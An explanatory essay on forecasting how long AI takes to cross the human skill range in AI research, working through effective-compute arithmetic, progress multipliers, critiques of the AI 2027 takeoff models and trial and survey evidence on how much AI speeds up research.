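# Why a constant compute growth rate understates how fast AI crosses the human range in AI research

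## Dividing the width of the human range by a constant growth rate

People vary widely in how well they do AI research (designing, training and testing AI systems), and AI systems now do parts of it themselves. Forecasters therefore ask how long AI will take to go from the level of a weak human researcher to that of the best one. They usually estimate this by dividing the distance between the two levels by the speed at which AI improves.

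Forecasters express both quantities in compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and more of it has generally produced more capable models. Better methods, such as an improved design or cleaner data, let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Algorithmic efficiency (A) measures this improvement, so doubling A halves the training compute needed for a given capability. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer who uses ten times the training compute and methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute, and should get a model as capable as the old methods would have produced with thirty times the operations.

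These quantities grow by multiplication, so counting in orders of magnitude is easier. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, two are a factor of a hundred, and a factor of three is log10(3), or about 0.48 orders.

The human range in AI research is the span of skill from a weak human AI researcher to the best one. Its width (W) is the number of orders of magnitude of effective compute between the two ends. If W is 2, matching the best researcher takes 100 times as much effective compute as matching a weak one.

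### The constant-rate estimate

Suppose training compute grows by one fixed factor every year and algorithmic efficiency by another. Effective compute then grows by the product of the two factors, and the orders of magnitude add:

T = W / (c + a)

In this constant-rate estimate, T is the crossing time in years, and c and a are the yearly growth of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, in orders of magnitude.

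Suppose training compute grows 4.5x a year, algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, and the range is 2 orders of magnitude wide. Then c is 0.65 and a is 0.48, which add up to 1.13 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 13.5. The crossing takes 2 / 1.13, or about 1.8 years. A range 1 order wide would take 0.9 years, and a range 4 orders wide would take 3.5 years. Each order takes the same time, about ten and a half months.

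*Training compute of frontier AI models*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts growth up to May 2024 at 4x to 5x a year, and 4.5x is the middle of that range. The fitted rate was 4.2x for frontier models after 2018 and 5x for the largest language models after mid-2020. Epoch AI's more recent *Trends in AI* puts growth for frontier language models since 2020 at 5x a year, which would shorten the time in the example only from 1.8 years to 1.7. Epoch AI traced the growth since 2018 to more chips per training run (1.7x a year), longer runs (1.5x) and faster chips (1.4x).

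The 3x for algorithmic efficiency is much less certain. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, training data and date. The date term implied that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8x gain a year, with a range from 1.8x to 5.3x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, compares this with two other estimates, and all three lie between about 3x and 4x a year. But Ho and colleagues left out everything developers do to a model after its main training run, which has since become a large part of the work.

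Anson Ho, the study's first author, now thinks 3x is too low. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he guesses 10x a year, counting all training, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. The table repeats the division for his range, holding compute growth at 4.5x. The crossing times are illustrative calculations.

| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Orders of effective compute a year | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 4 |
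|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.95 | 1.0 years | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 3x | 1.13 | 0.9 years | 1.8 years | 3.5 years |
| 10x | 1.65 | 0.6 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 50x | 2.35 | 0.4 years | 0.9 years | 1.7 years |

The shorter times in the lower rows hold only if the width stays the same when the growth rate changes, and often it would not. Suppose a forecaster sets the width by adding up the effective compute gained between two past models released two years apart. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, the models are 2.3 orders of magnitude apart; if it grows 10x a year, they are 3.3 orders apart. Dividing each width by the corresponding growth rate of effective compute gives two years in both cases. A higher estimate of algorithmic progress shortens the forecast only if the width comes from some other kind of evidence.

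The growth rate also depends on which algorithmic progress is counted. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell 16x to 60x a year from 2023 to 2025. This rate applies to later developers reaching a capability that somebody else already has. Part of the fall can come from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Distillation reduces the compute needed to match existing capabilities but does not by itself give the leading developer a better model, and crossing the human range for the first time requires better models. The catch-up rate is therefore the wrong number for the denominator.

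Also, c and a are not fully separate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared older and newer model designs at several small training scales and found that the newer designs saved more compute as the scale rose. At 10^15 operations the Transformer, the design behind current language models, needed about 6 times less compute than the older LSTM design; at 3 × 10^16 it needed 26 times less. Some of the measured growth in A may therefore come from an old invention saving more compute as training runs get larger. If so, a slowdown in compute would slow A as well, and extra research effort would raise A less than the historical record suggests. The experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, so the larger savings at the frontier are extrapolated across five more orders of magnitude.

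### How wide the range is for AI researchers

The width of the human range is the weakest input. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, estimates the effect of each tenfold increase in effective compute, though its author calls the argument speculative. The post guesses that each increase gives three times as many copies of an AI, each running 1.25 times faster, and also moves the AI up the ranking of human professionals by a factor of 20, for instance from 2,000th best to 100th. As an alternative to the factor of 20, it suggests a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations of skill, with "huge error bars". (A standard deviation measures spread. On a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the middle outperforms about 84% of people.)

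The support for this estimate is indirect. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 on exams such as the American law school admission test, and had perhaps 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute. Successive OpenAI reasoning models, apparently about one order of magnitude apart, also gained about one standard deviation each on competitive programming and mathematics. Other comparisons suggest a much bigger gain per order of magnitude: 2 to 6 standard deviations from the relation between brain size and IQ in humans, and 2 to 4 from the training record of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program. The author gives more weight to the machine learning evidence. None of these comparisons concerns research, where the work takes weeks and there is no answer key.

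Converting these guesses into a width requires choosing the two ends of the range. In one of the post's examples, the median employee of a leading AI company is 1.5 standard deviations above the middle of a field of 2 million people, and the few best researchers are 4.5 above it. At 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude, that gap of 3 standard deviations is 2.5 orders wide. The gap is wider when measured by rank. On a bell curve, the two positions are roughly the 134,000th and the 7th best in the field, a factor of about 20,000, which takes 3.3 orders at a factor of 20 per order. The author expects the ranking version to be more accurate near the top of the human range, which favours the larger figure. Using 2 to 6 standard deviations per order instead shrinks the gap to between 0.5 and 1.5 orders. Starting from the middle of the whole field, about five standard deviations below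 its best person, widens the gap to 4.2 orders at the original rate of 1.2.

So the width could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. At a constant 1.13 orders a year, crossing it would take from five months to more than three and a half years. The running example uses a width of 2 orders, a convenient value within that range. The Redwood Research author also warns that AI skills do not line up with human ones. A system might match the best researchers at writing code but be worse than a middling one at choosing what to work on, and a single width doesn't capture that difference.

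Uncertainty about the width of the human range affects both the estimated crossing time and how much AI progress could speed up during the crossing. If the range spans only half an order of magnitude of compute, AI crosses it in about five months even at the old growth rate, so a developer has little time to use its current model to help build a better one. A range of 4 orders of magnitude leaves time to do this several times.

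### Why chess fits the division and AI research may not

Chess has a long enough record to test the division. Players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often each player wins. The human range runs from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, the highest rating a person has reached. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found that ten times more computing power went with 242 more Elo points, and that the computing power chess programs used grew 38% a year, or 0.14 orders of magnitude. This is compute used while playing, not in training, but the arithmetic has the same form. The 2,082 points of the human range equal 8.6 orders of magnitude, which would take about 61 years at that growth rate. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the crossing from 1957 to 2006, or 49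 years, though it found no well-sourced ratings for the earliest programs.

That estimate is a quarter too long, partly because it counts only hardware. Thompson and colleagues found that programs gained 37.6 points a year in total, compared with the 34 that computing power alone would give. At 37.6 points a year, the crossing takes 55 years. The rates also come from data that include the crossing, so this calculation checks consistency but doesn't prove that anyone could have forecast the date. Still, a fixed rate gives a respectable estimate for a process that lasted half a century.

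Dividing by a constant growth rate works for chess because the programs' strength did not affect how fast computing power grew or algorithms improved. A program rated 2400 was no more useful to a chip designer than one rated 1200, and it could not write a better chess program. Computing power grew because of the semiconductor industry, and the algorithms improved because people worked on them.

As an AI gets better at AI research, it can do more to raise a, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. A model near the bottom of the human range may do little more than save researchers some typing. A model halfway up might run experiments and find errors that would otherwise take a team weeks, and the developer can run many copies of it. If that help is large enough, a is higher in the second half of the crossing than in the first, and a forecaster who keeps it at 0.48 will predict too late a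 date. The effect on c is slower because increasing training compute requires more chips, buildings and electricity.

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1959, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpasses people at all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can. Good's argument applies only once a machine surpasses every human, but an AI that is still worse than the best researcher can change the growth rate earlier, inside the human range, if it is already useful to a research team.

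*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) calculates the crossing time by separating the size of the gap from the speed of crossing it. Its gap differs from the human range, running from AI that could readily perform a fifth of all cognitive tasks to AI that could perform them all. Without AI feedback, crossing 4 orders of magnitude at 0.5 a year takes eight years. Letting automation change the speed during the crossing shortens that time. The separation is useful because people can disagree about the width based on evidence from exams and rankings, and about the speed based on evidence of how much work AI does in research.

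The claim that a constant growth rate understates how fast AI crosses the human range in AI research could be false. As Redwood Research's author points out, steady progress in algorithmic efficiency has taken steadily more researchers and more compute. If new ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds to the effort of finding them, the growth rate a will fall during the crossing, and the constant rate will be too fast. In the illustration, a drop in a from 3x to 2x a year lengthens the crossing from 1.8 years to 2.1. If compute growth fell from 4.5x to 2x instead, with algorithmic efficiency still growing 3x, the crossing would take 2.6 years.

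## Calculating the crossing time when the growth rate changes

When AI help raises the growth rate partway through the human range, a forecaster has to calculate how long each part takes and add the times.

In the running example, suppose effective compute grows by 1.13 orders of magnitude a year over the first order of magnitude and twice as fast over the second. The first takes 1 / 1.13, or 0.88 years, and the second takes 0.44 years, so the crossing takes 1.3 years instead of the 1.8 years it would take if growth stayed at the first rate. Dividing 2 by the average of the two rates gives 1.2 years, which is too short because the average weights the rates equally, although the slower one lasts twice as long.

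If the rate changes continuously, the steps have to be smaller. Let x be the orders of magnitude of effective compute gained since the bottom of the range, so that x runs from 0 to W. Let g(x) be the growth rate at that point, in orders of magnitude a year. A small step dx takes dx / g(x) years, and adding up all the steps gives an integral:

T = ∫ dx / g(x), from x = 0 to x = W

With a constant g this becomes W / g, the constant-rate estimate.

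The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the same integral to find when an AI reaches a given level of capability. He writes A for the capability and f(A) for the speed at which it rises, and integrates 1 / f(A) from the starting level to the target. The speed has to be positive at every level on the way, so if growth stopped anywhere in the human range, AI would never reach the level of the best researcher. Even if growth only slowed to 0.1 orders a year for a tenth of an order, the crossing would take about a year longer.

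Ord also warns that AI capability has no agreed scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, so the same progress can look steady or accelerating depending on the measure. The crossing time is the same on any scale, because changing the scale multiplies the size of each step and the growth rate by the same factor, which cancels when the step size is divided by the growth rate.

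### Why the slow early part counts most

Suppose for now that AI speeds up all growth in effective compute, and let m(x) be the multiplier at point x, so that the growth rate there is m(x) times the starting rate. The crossing time is then the constant-rate estimate multiplied by the average of 1 / m(x) over the range. Put the other way round, it is the constant-rate estimate divided by the harmonic mean of the multiplier. (The harmonic mean of a set of numbers is 1 divided by the average of their reciprocals.)

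Small values dominate a harmonic mean. If the multiplier is 1 over the lower half of the range and 9 over the upper half, its ordinary average is 5 but its harmonic mean is only 1.8. Raising the 9 to 90 brings the harmonic mean to just under 2. No upper-half multiplier can raise it above 2, because the lower half alone takes half of the constant-rate time, which is 0.88 years in the running example. Keeping the 9 and doubling the lower-half multiplier from 1 to 2 raises the harmonic mean to 3.3.

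The crossing time depends more on how much a fairly weak AI researcher speeds up research than on how much faster research would go once AI matched the best researchers, because AI is fairly weak for most of the crossing. Forecasters often argue about the later speedup.

### Two ways the multiplier could rise

The multiplier probably rises gradually, and the crossing time depends on the shape of the rise. Take a multiplier that starts at 1 at the bottom of the range and reaches S at the top. There are two simple shapes:

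- In a geometric rise, each order of magnitude multiplies m by the same factor, so m(x) = S^(x/W). The average of 1 / m is (1 − 1/S) / ln S, where ln is the natural logarithm. The constant-rate estimate is too long by a factor of ln S / (1 − 1/S).
- In a linear rise, each order of magnitude adds the same amount to m, so m(x) = 1 + (S − 1)x/W. The average of 1 / m is ln S / (S − 1), and the constant-rate estimate is too long by a factor of (S − 1) / ln S.

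The table gives these factors for four values of S. The factors do not depend on the width of the range or on the starting growth rate.

| Multiplier at the top (S) | Geometric: multiplier halfway | Geometric: constant-rate time too long by | Linear: multiplier halfway | Linear: constant-rate time too long by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.4x | 1.5 | 1.4x |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.0x | 3 | 2.5x |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.6x | 5.5 | 3.9x |
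| 25 | 5 | 3.4x | 13 | 7.5x |

The halfway columns show why the two shapes give different crossing times. With S at 25, the multiplier halfway through the range is 13 for a linear rise but only 5 for a geometric one. Most of the geometric rise comes near the end of the range, when growth is already fast and little time remains to save. At S = 2 the two shapes give almost the same answer, so the choice matters only to forecasters who expect a large multiplier at the top.

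*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which accompanies the superintelligence scenario *AI 2027*, uses an exponential rise, which corresponds to the geometric shape. Its progress multiplier compares the speed of algorithmic progress with and without AI, so at a multiplier of 5, one week with AI is worth five weeks without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess a multiplier of 5 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that matches the best human coder on AI research tasks but is much faster and cheap enough to run in many copies. They guess 25 for an AI that does the same for the whole job of an AI researcher. They estimate that people without AI help or more training compute would need about 4 years to get from the first to the second.

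At a constant multiplier of 5, the 4-year gap takes 0.8 years, and at 25 it takes about 0.16 years. If the multiplier rises geometrically from 5 to 25, its harmonic mean is about 10 and the gap takes about 0.4 years. The median in Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation is 0.3 years, partly because they give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. The two multipliers and the 4 years are guesses informed by small surveys of AI researchers, so they are much less certain than the arithmetic.

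### When AI speeds up only the algorithms

Kokotajlo and Lifland hold training compute fixed, so all the progress in their calculation is algorithmic. In the running example training compute grows as well, and AI does little to speed that up in the short run. The growth rate then has a part that the multiplier affects and a part that it doesn't:

g(x) = c + a × m(x)

As before, c is 0.65 and a is 0.48. If the multiplier is 5 at the top of the range, growth there is 0.65 + 2.39, or 3.04 orders a year, which is only 2.7 times the starting rate of 1.13.

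The next table calculates the crossing time when the multiplier rises geometrically to 5. It splits the crossing into four steps of half an order of magnitude each and uses the multiplier at the middle of each step.

| Part of the range (orders of magnitude) | Multiplier | Growth rate (orders a year) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.24 | 4.9 months |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.8 | 1.53 | 3.9 months |
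| 1 to 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.96 | 3.1 months |
| 1.5 to 2 | 4.1 | 2.60 | 2.3 months |

The crossing takes a total of 14.2 months, or 1.2 years, and the exact integral gives the same result to one decimal place. At the constant rate, each step takes 5.3 months and the crossing takes 21 months. If the multiplier rises linearly to 5 instead, the crossing takes 12 months.

Repeating the calculation with other multipliers shows how much the steady growth of training compute dilutes the effect. All times are illustrative, and the constant-rate estimate is 21 months in every case.

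| Multiplier at the top (S) | Geometric, all growth sped up | Geometric, algorithms only | Linear, all growth sped up | Linear, algorithms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 months | 18 months | 15 months | 18 months |
| 5 | 11 months | 14 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 8 months | 12 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| 25 | 6 months | 9 months | 3 months | 5 months |

The amount of dilution depends on how much of the starting growth comes from algorithms. In the running example the share is 42%, so a multiplier of 25 on algorithms makes effective compute grow about 11 times as fast. As a similar rule of thumb, Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current progress to training compute, so at high multipliers overall progress speeds up by about half as much as algorithmic progress does. If algorithmic efficiency grows 10x a year, as Anson Ho guesses, its share rises to 60%.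 A geometric rise in the multiplier to 5 then shortens the crossing from 1.2 years to 0.7, a factor of 1.7, compared with 1.5 in the running example.

Compute growth shortens the crossing even though it dilutes the multiplier. If training compute stopped growing, the multiplier would apply to all the remaining growth, but the starting rate would be only 0.48 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate the crossing would take 4.2 years. A multiplier rising geometrically to 5 would halve that to 2.1 years, which is still longer than the 1.8 years the crossing takes with compute growth and no multiplier.

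Adding c and a × m assumes that better algorithms are equally useful whatever the size of the training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme alternative, based on the finding that newer designs save more compute at larger scales. In it, an algorithmic improvement raises capability only while there is enough training compute to use it. Without that compute, AI could speed up algorithmic research tenfold without producing better models, and the speed of the crossing would depend on compute growth. The truth is probably somewhere between this and simple addition, so adding the two rates probably makes the algorithms-only times above too short.

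### How the shape of the rise moved a published forecast

A correction to another *AI 2027* forecast, which estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive, shows how much the shape can matter. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, explains how the forecast's code simulated the crossing one day at a time. The code measured progress in "2024 months", each equal to a month of progress at the 2024 pace. For each day, it calculated the multiplier from the progress so far, averaged it with a rate of 1 for compute, and added a day's progress at that average rate to the total. It stopped when the total reached the number of months the crossing would have taken at the 2024 pace. This is the algorithms-only integral with equal shares for algorithms and compute.

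Titotal tested the formula for the rising multiplier by extending it back to 2022. It gave a multiplier of about 0.6, which would mean that AI was slowing research down. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools from 2022–2024 sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. Titotal calculated that if the multiplier were 1 in 2022 and 1.1 at the start of the forecast, the same formula would give only 1.17 for a superhuman coder.

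The code mistakenly made the speed-up multiplier itself rise geometrically from 1.1, so it could fall below 1 when run backwards. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Eli Lifland explains that he had meant the gain, which is the multiplier minus 1, to rise geometrically, because he thought going from a 10% speed-up to 20% is about as hard as going from 20% to 40%. With his median values, the multiplier rises from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway through, it is 3.06 in the code but 1.87 in the intended version, which never falls below 1 when run backwards.

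Correcting this formula made the median arrival date of the superhuman coder 9 months later. The integral gives a similar delay of 8 months. A crossing that would take 60 months at the 2024 pace, roughly the median requirement in that forecast, takes 31 months if the multiplier rises as coded and 39 if it rises as intended. Both versions start and end at the same multipliers, so the difference comes entirely from the middle of the range, where there is the least evidence.

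In the running example, the crossing takes 1.3 years if the gain rises geometrically from 0.1 to 4, compared with 1.2 for the plain geometric rise and 1.0 for the linear one. Ord finds it plausible that growth climbs from human speed towards some much higher machine speed and then levels off, because each round of improvement takes a minimum time. If the multiplier rose geometrically to 5 by the middle of the range and stayed there, the crossing would take 11 months. If it stayed at 1 until the middle and then jumped to 5, the crossing would take 15 months.

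### When the help arrives late

The integral assumes that AI at point x of the range helps with research as soon as developers have the effective compute to build it. In practice they have to train it first, and researchers work with the previous model until then. Ord points out that the feedback from better AI to better research therefore comes in steps, which can last months or years. He suggests modelling this with a delay, so that today's growth rate depends on AI's capability some time ago.

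A simple way to model the delay is to hold the multiplier fixed between one model and the next. If developers build a new model every half order of magnitude, the first half order goes at the old rate, the second at the rate that a model half an order up the range makes possible, and so on. If the multiplier rises geometrically to 5, the running example then takes 16 months instead of 14. It takes 18 months if a new model arrives only every full order, and the full 21 months if none arrives during the crossing, because the multiplier never changes.

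The delay before better AI speeds up research matters most when the human range is narrow. If the range spans half an order of magnitude, a developer would cross it in five months at a constant growth rate. A developer who needs six months to train and deploy a model would therefore cross the range before the better AI could help. The constant-rate estimate would then be right, even though AI at the top of the range could make research five times faster.

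### Mistakes in applying the formula

The starting growth rate of 3x a year may already include some help from AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains that researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as a residual, the growth in capability left over after accounting for training compute. The measured rate therefore includes whatever AI tools contributed during the years measured. A progress multiplier compares research with AI to research without it, so multiplying the measured rate by it counts any early help twice.

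The measured growth rate already includes any speedup from AI at the time, so the multiplier at each point has to be divided by its value during the measurement period. Suppose AI was already speeding up algorithmic progress 1.5 times when researchers measured the 3x rate, and the multiplier rises geometrically from 1.5 at the bottom of the range to 5 at the top. Relative to the measured rate, the multiplier rises from 1 to 3.3, and the crossing takes 1.3 years. Applying the uncorrected multipliers to the measured rate gives 1.0 years. With 1.1 in place of 1.5, the error is less than a month, so the size of the correction depends on how much AI was already helping, which has to be measured.

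Another mistake is to apply the multiplier from the top of the range to the whole range. This is easy to do because surveys and forecasts tend to be about a finished product, such as an AI that can do everything the best researcher does. Dividing 2 orders of magnitude by the top growth rate of 3.04 orders of magnitude per year gives a crossing time of 8 months, while a geometric rise in the multiplier gives 14. With a multiplier of 25, the error is larger, giving 2 months instead of 9. The top rate applies after the crossing.

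Confusing time with effective compute is a harder mistake to notice. A forecaster who says that the progress multiplier grows exponentially could mean over years or over orders of magnitude of effective compute, and these are different paths. If AI speeds up all growth, a multiplier that grows exponentially over years rises linearly with orders of magnitude of effective compute. When S is 25, the constant-rate estimate of the crossing time is 7.5 times too long if the multiplier grows exponentially over years, and 3.4 times too long if it grows exponentially over orders of magnitude.

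Making the multiplier depend on the date can also make a forecast contradict itself. Suppose a forecaster starts from the constant-rate estimate, which puts AI at the top of the human range in 21 months, and assumes that the multiplier will climb exponentially to 5 by then. When the faster growth is added up month by month, AI reaches the top after 15 months. The assumed schedule puts the multiplier at only 3.2 on that date, but the forecaster believes that AI at the top of the range multiplies progress by 5. Making the multiplier depend on the AI's position in the range removes the contradiction and gives 14 months.

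Some parts of the growth rate, such as the growth of compute, depend mostly on the date. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI development, includes both changes that depend on the date and changes that depend on capability. Its measure of capability runs from 0, for AI that automates coding, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Research productivity rises geometrically over this range, to ten times its starting level. Separately, growing compute doubles research capacity every year. The simple integral no longer applies, because the rate at a given capability also depends on when AI gets there. But the rate is proportional to productivity times research capacity, so the calculation can separate the two. AI reaches a capability of 1 when research capacity, added up over the months, equals the integral of 1 divided by productivity over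 the range.

In that model the crossing takes 18 months at full speed. If productivity stayed at its starting value while compute kept growing, the crossing would take about 30 months. The tenfold gain in productivity therefore shortens the crossing by a factor of 1.7, compared with 2.6 for a geometric rise to 10 in the first table above. This reduction is smaller because a slower crossing gives compute more time to grow, which makes up for part of the missing AI help.

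## Estimating how much AI speeds up AI research

Published figures for the effect of AI on research work run from a 19% slowdown to a 52-fold speed-up. Much of that spread comes from people measuring different things:

- Time saved on a task is how much sooner someone finishes a given piece of work with AI than without it.
- Output is how much work a person produces in a day, such as the number of lines of code.
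- The effort multiplier (M) is how many times greater total research effort is with AI help. Research effort combines people's work of every kind with the compute they use for experiments.
- The progress multiplier (S), used above, is the same comparison for the speed of algorithmic progress.

The crossing time depends on the progress multiplier, which nobody has measured directly. Studies measure time saved and output, which forecasters have to convert into effort and then into progress, and the estimated speedup usually shrinks during the conversion.

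### Why a hundredfold speed-up of coding may not double research

Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours on a project: 20 writing code, 8 deciding what to test, 8 waiting for experiments and reading the results, and 4 talking to colleagues. An AI makes the coding 100 times faster and changes nothing else. The coding now takes 12 minutes and the whole project takes 20.2 hours, so research goes 1.98 times as fast. Even instant coding would leave 20 hours of other work, so faster coding alone cannot speed up the project more than 2 times.

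Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Making coding 100 times faster would make research 1.25 times as fast if coding was a fifth of the work, and 4.8 times as fast if it was four fifths. Once s is large, the overall speedup depends almost entirely on the share of the work that stays slow.

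The law assumes that researchers do the same project in the same way. In practice they use more code when code becomes cheap. Someone who used to think hard about which of ten experiments to code might now code all ten. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses a standard formula from economics that allows for this:

U = [b × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − b)]^(1 / (σ − 1))

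U is the multiplier on a researcher's total output, b is the share of their time that coding took before AI, and g is the multiplier on coding speed. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code can replace other work. At σ = 0 it can't, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law, while at σ = 1 it becomes g^b. The table applies the formula to a researcher who spent half their time coding before AI.

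| Speed-up of coding (g) | Total output, σ = 0 | Total output, σ = 0.5 | Total output, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.5x | 1.6x | 1.7x |
| 10x | 1.8x | 2.3x | 3.2x |
| 100x | 2.0x | 3.3x | 10x |

σ hardly affects the estimated speed-up of research when coding speeds up threefold, but it changes the estimate by a factor of five when coding speeds up a hundredfold. A very large speed-up on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of how much research as a whole speeds up.

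Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that as the company's Claude models produced more code for its own work, people's capacity to review that code became a new bottleneck.

### Trials and surveys

Becker, Rush and colleagues ran a randomised trial for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects, to which the developers had contributed for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

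Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%.

Because the developers described each task before the coin flip, they could not make AI look better by splitting up the work or choosing easier tasks. But the trial measured only time on a task, for people who knew their code very well, using tools from early 2025. It is out of date as evidence about current AI, but it still gives reason to be cautious about self-reports, since the developers misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points.

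METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial now finished tasks 18% sooner with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% sooner to 9% later. The 47 new developers finished 4% sooner, with an interval from 15% sooner to 9% later. These are speedups of 1.2x and 1.04x.

METR considers both figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One explained that he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours and that would take him 20. The trial therefore lost the tasks on which AI helps most. The pay had also fallen to $50 an hour, and some developers could not say how long a task took because they worked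 on something else while an AI agent ran. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of steps on its own, such as editing and running code.)

Surveys avoid the refusals but depend on people's guesses. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers, how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x on three questions about the value of what they produced. METR also asked one of the value questions about other years, with medians of 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and a predicted 2.5x for March 2027.

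AI can increase researchers' speed more than the value of their work because they take on different tasks with it. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week using AI to make a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The week's work would have taken 3.9 weeks without AI (0.9 + 0.1 × 30), so by that measure the researcher is 3.9 times as fast. If the website matters little to the project, the value of the week's work has barely changed. Research effort depends on value, so the range from 1.4x to 2x is the better starting point for the multiplier.

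Even that range may be too high. METR found people partly through its own networks, and only about 2% of those it emailed replied. It examined seven people who had claimed gains of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions, and was confident that the two whose work was public had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. On the other hand, the questions cover only what one person produces, so they leave out research that agents do largely by themselves and any reorganisation of a team around agents.

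### Figures from AI companies

The people whose speed matters most work at the leading AI companies, where outsiders cannot run trials. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was about to release. The median respondent reported producing about 4x as much as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic published the result in the model's system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. It expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because many people may not have thought hard about the question.

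METR (2026) had already criticised how Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used an earlier staff survey. METR thought the survey gave little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answers and the way Anthropic framed it. METR also objected that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

Counts of code don't depend on opinion. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer added 8x as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made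 over 800 fixes to one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that these would have taken a person four years, which is more time than anyone had thought the job was worth.

The 52-fold figure comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic notes that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is.

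METR gave AI models a similar task on code that people had already improved many times in the NanoGPT speedrun. Volunteers in the speedrun compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026), METR started the models from a record set in March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 per attempt. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, and two older models made no real progress.

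METR also estimated the budget below which an AI gives more improvement per dollar than a person does. Its estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, compared with about $250,000 of human effort on the whole project. The speedrun is closer to frontier research than Anthropic's test is, because frontier researchers also work on code that other experts have already improved. The comparison didn't include newer models or researchers using AI.

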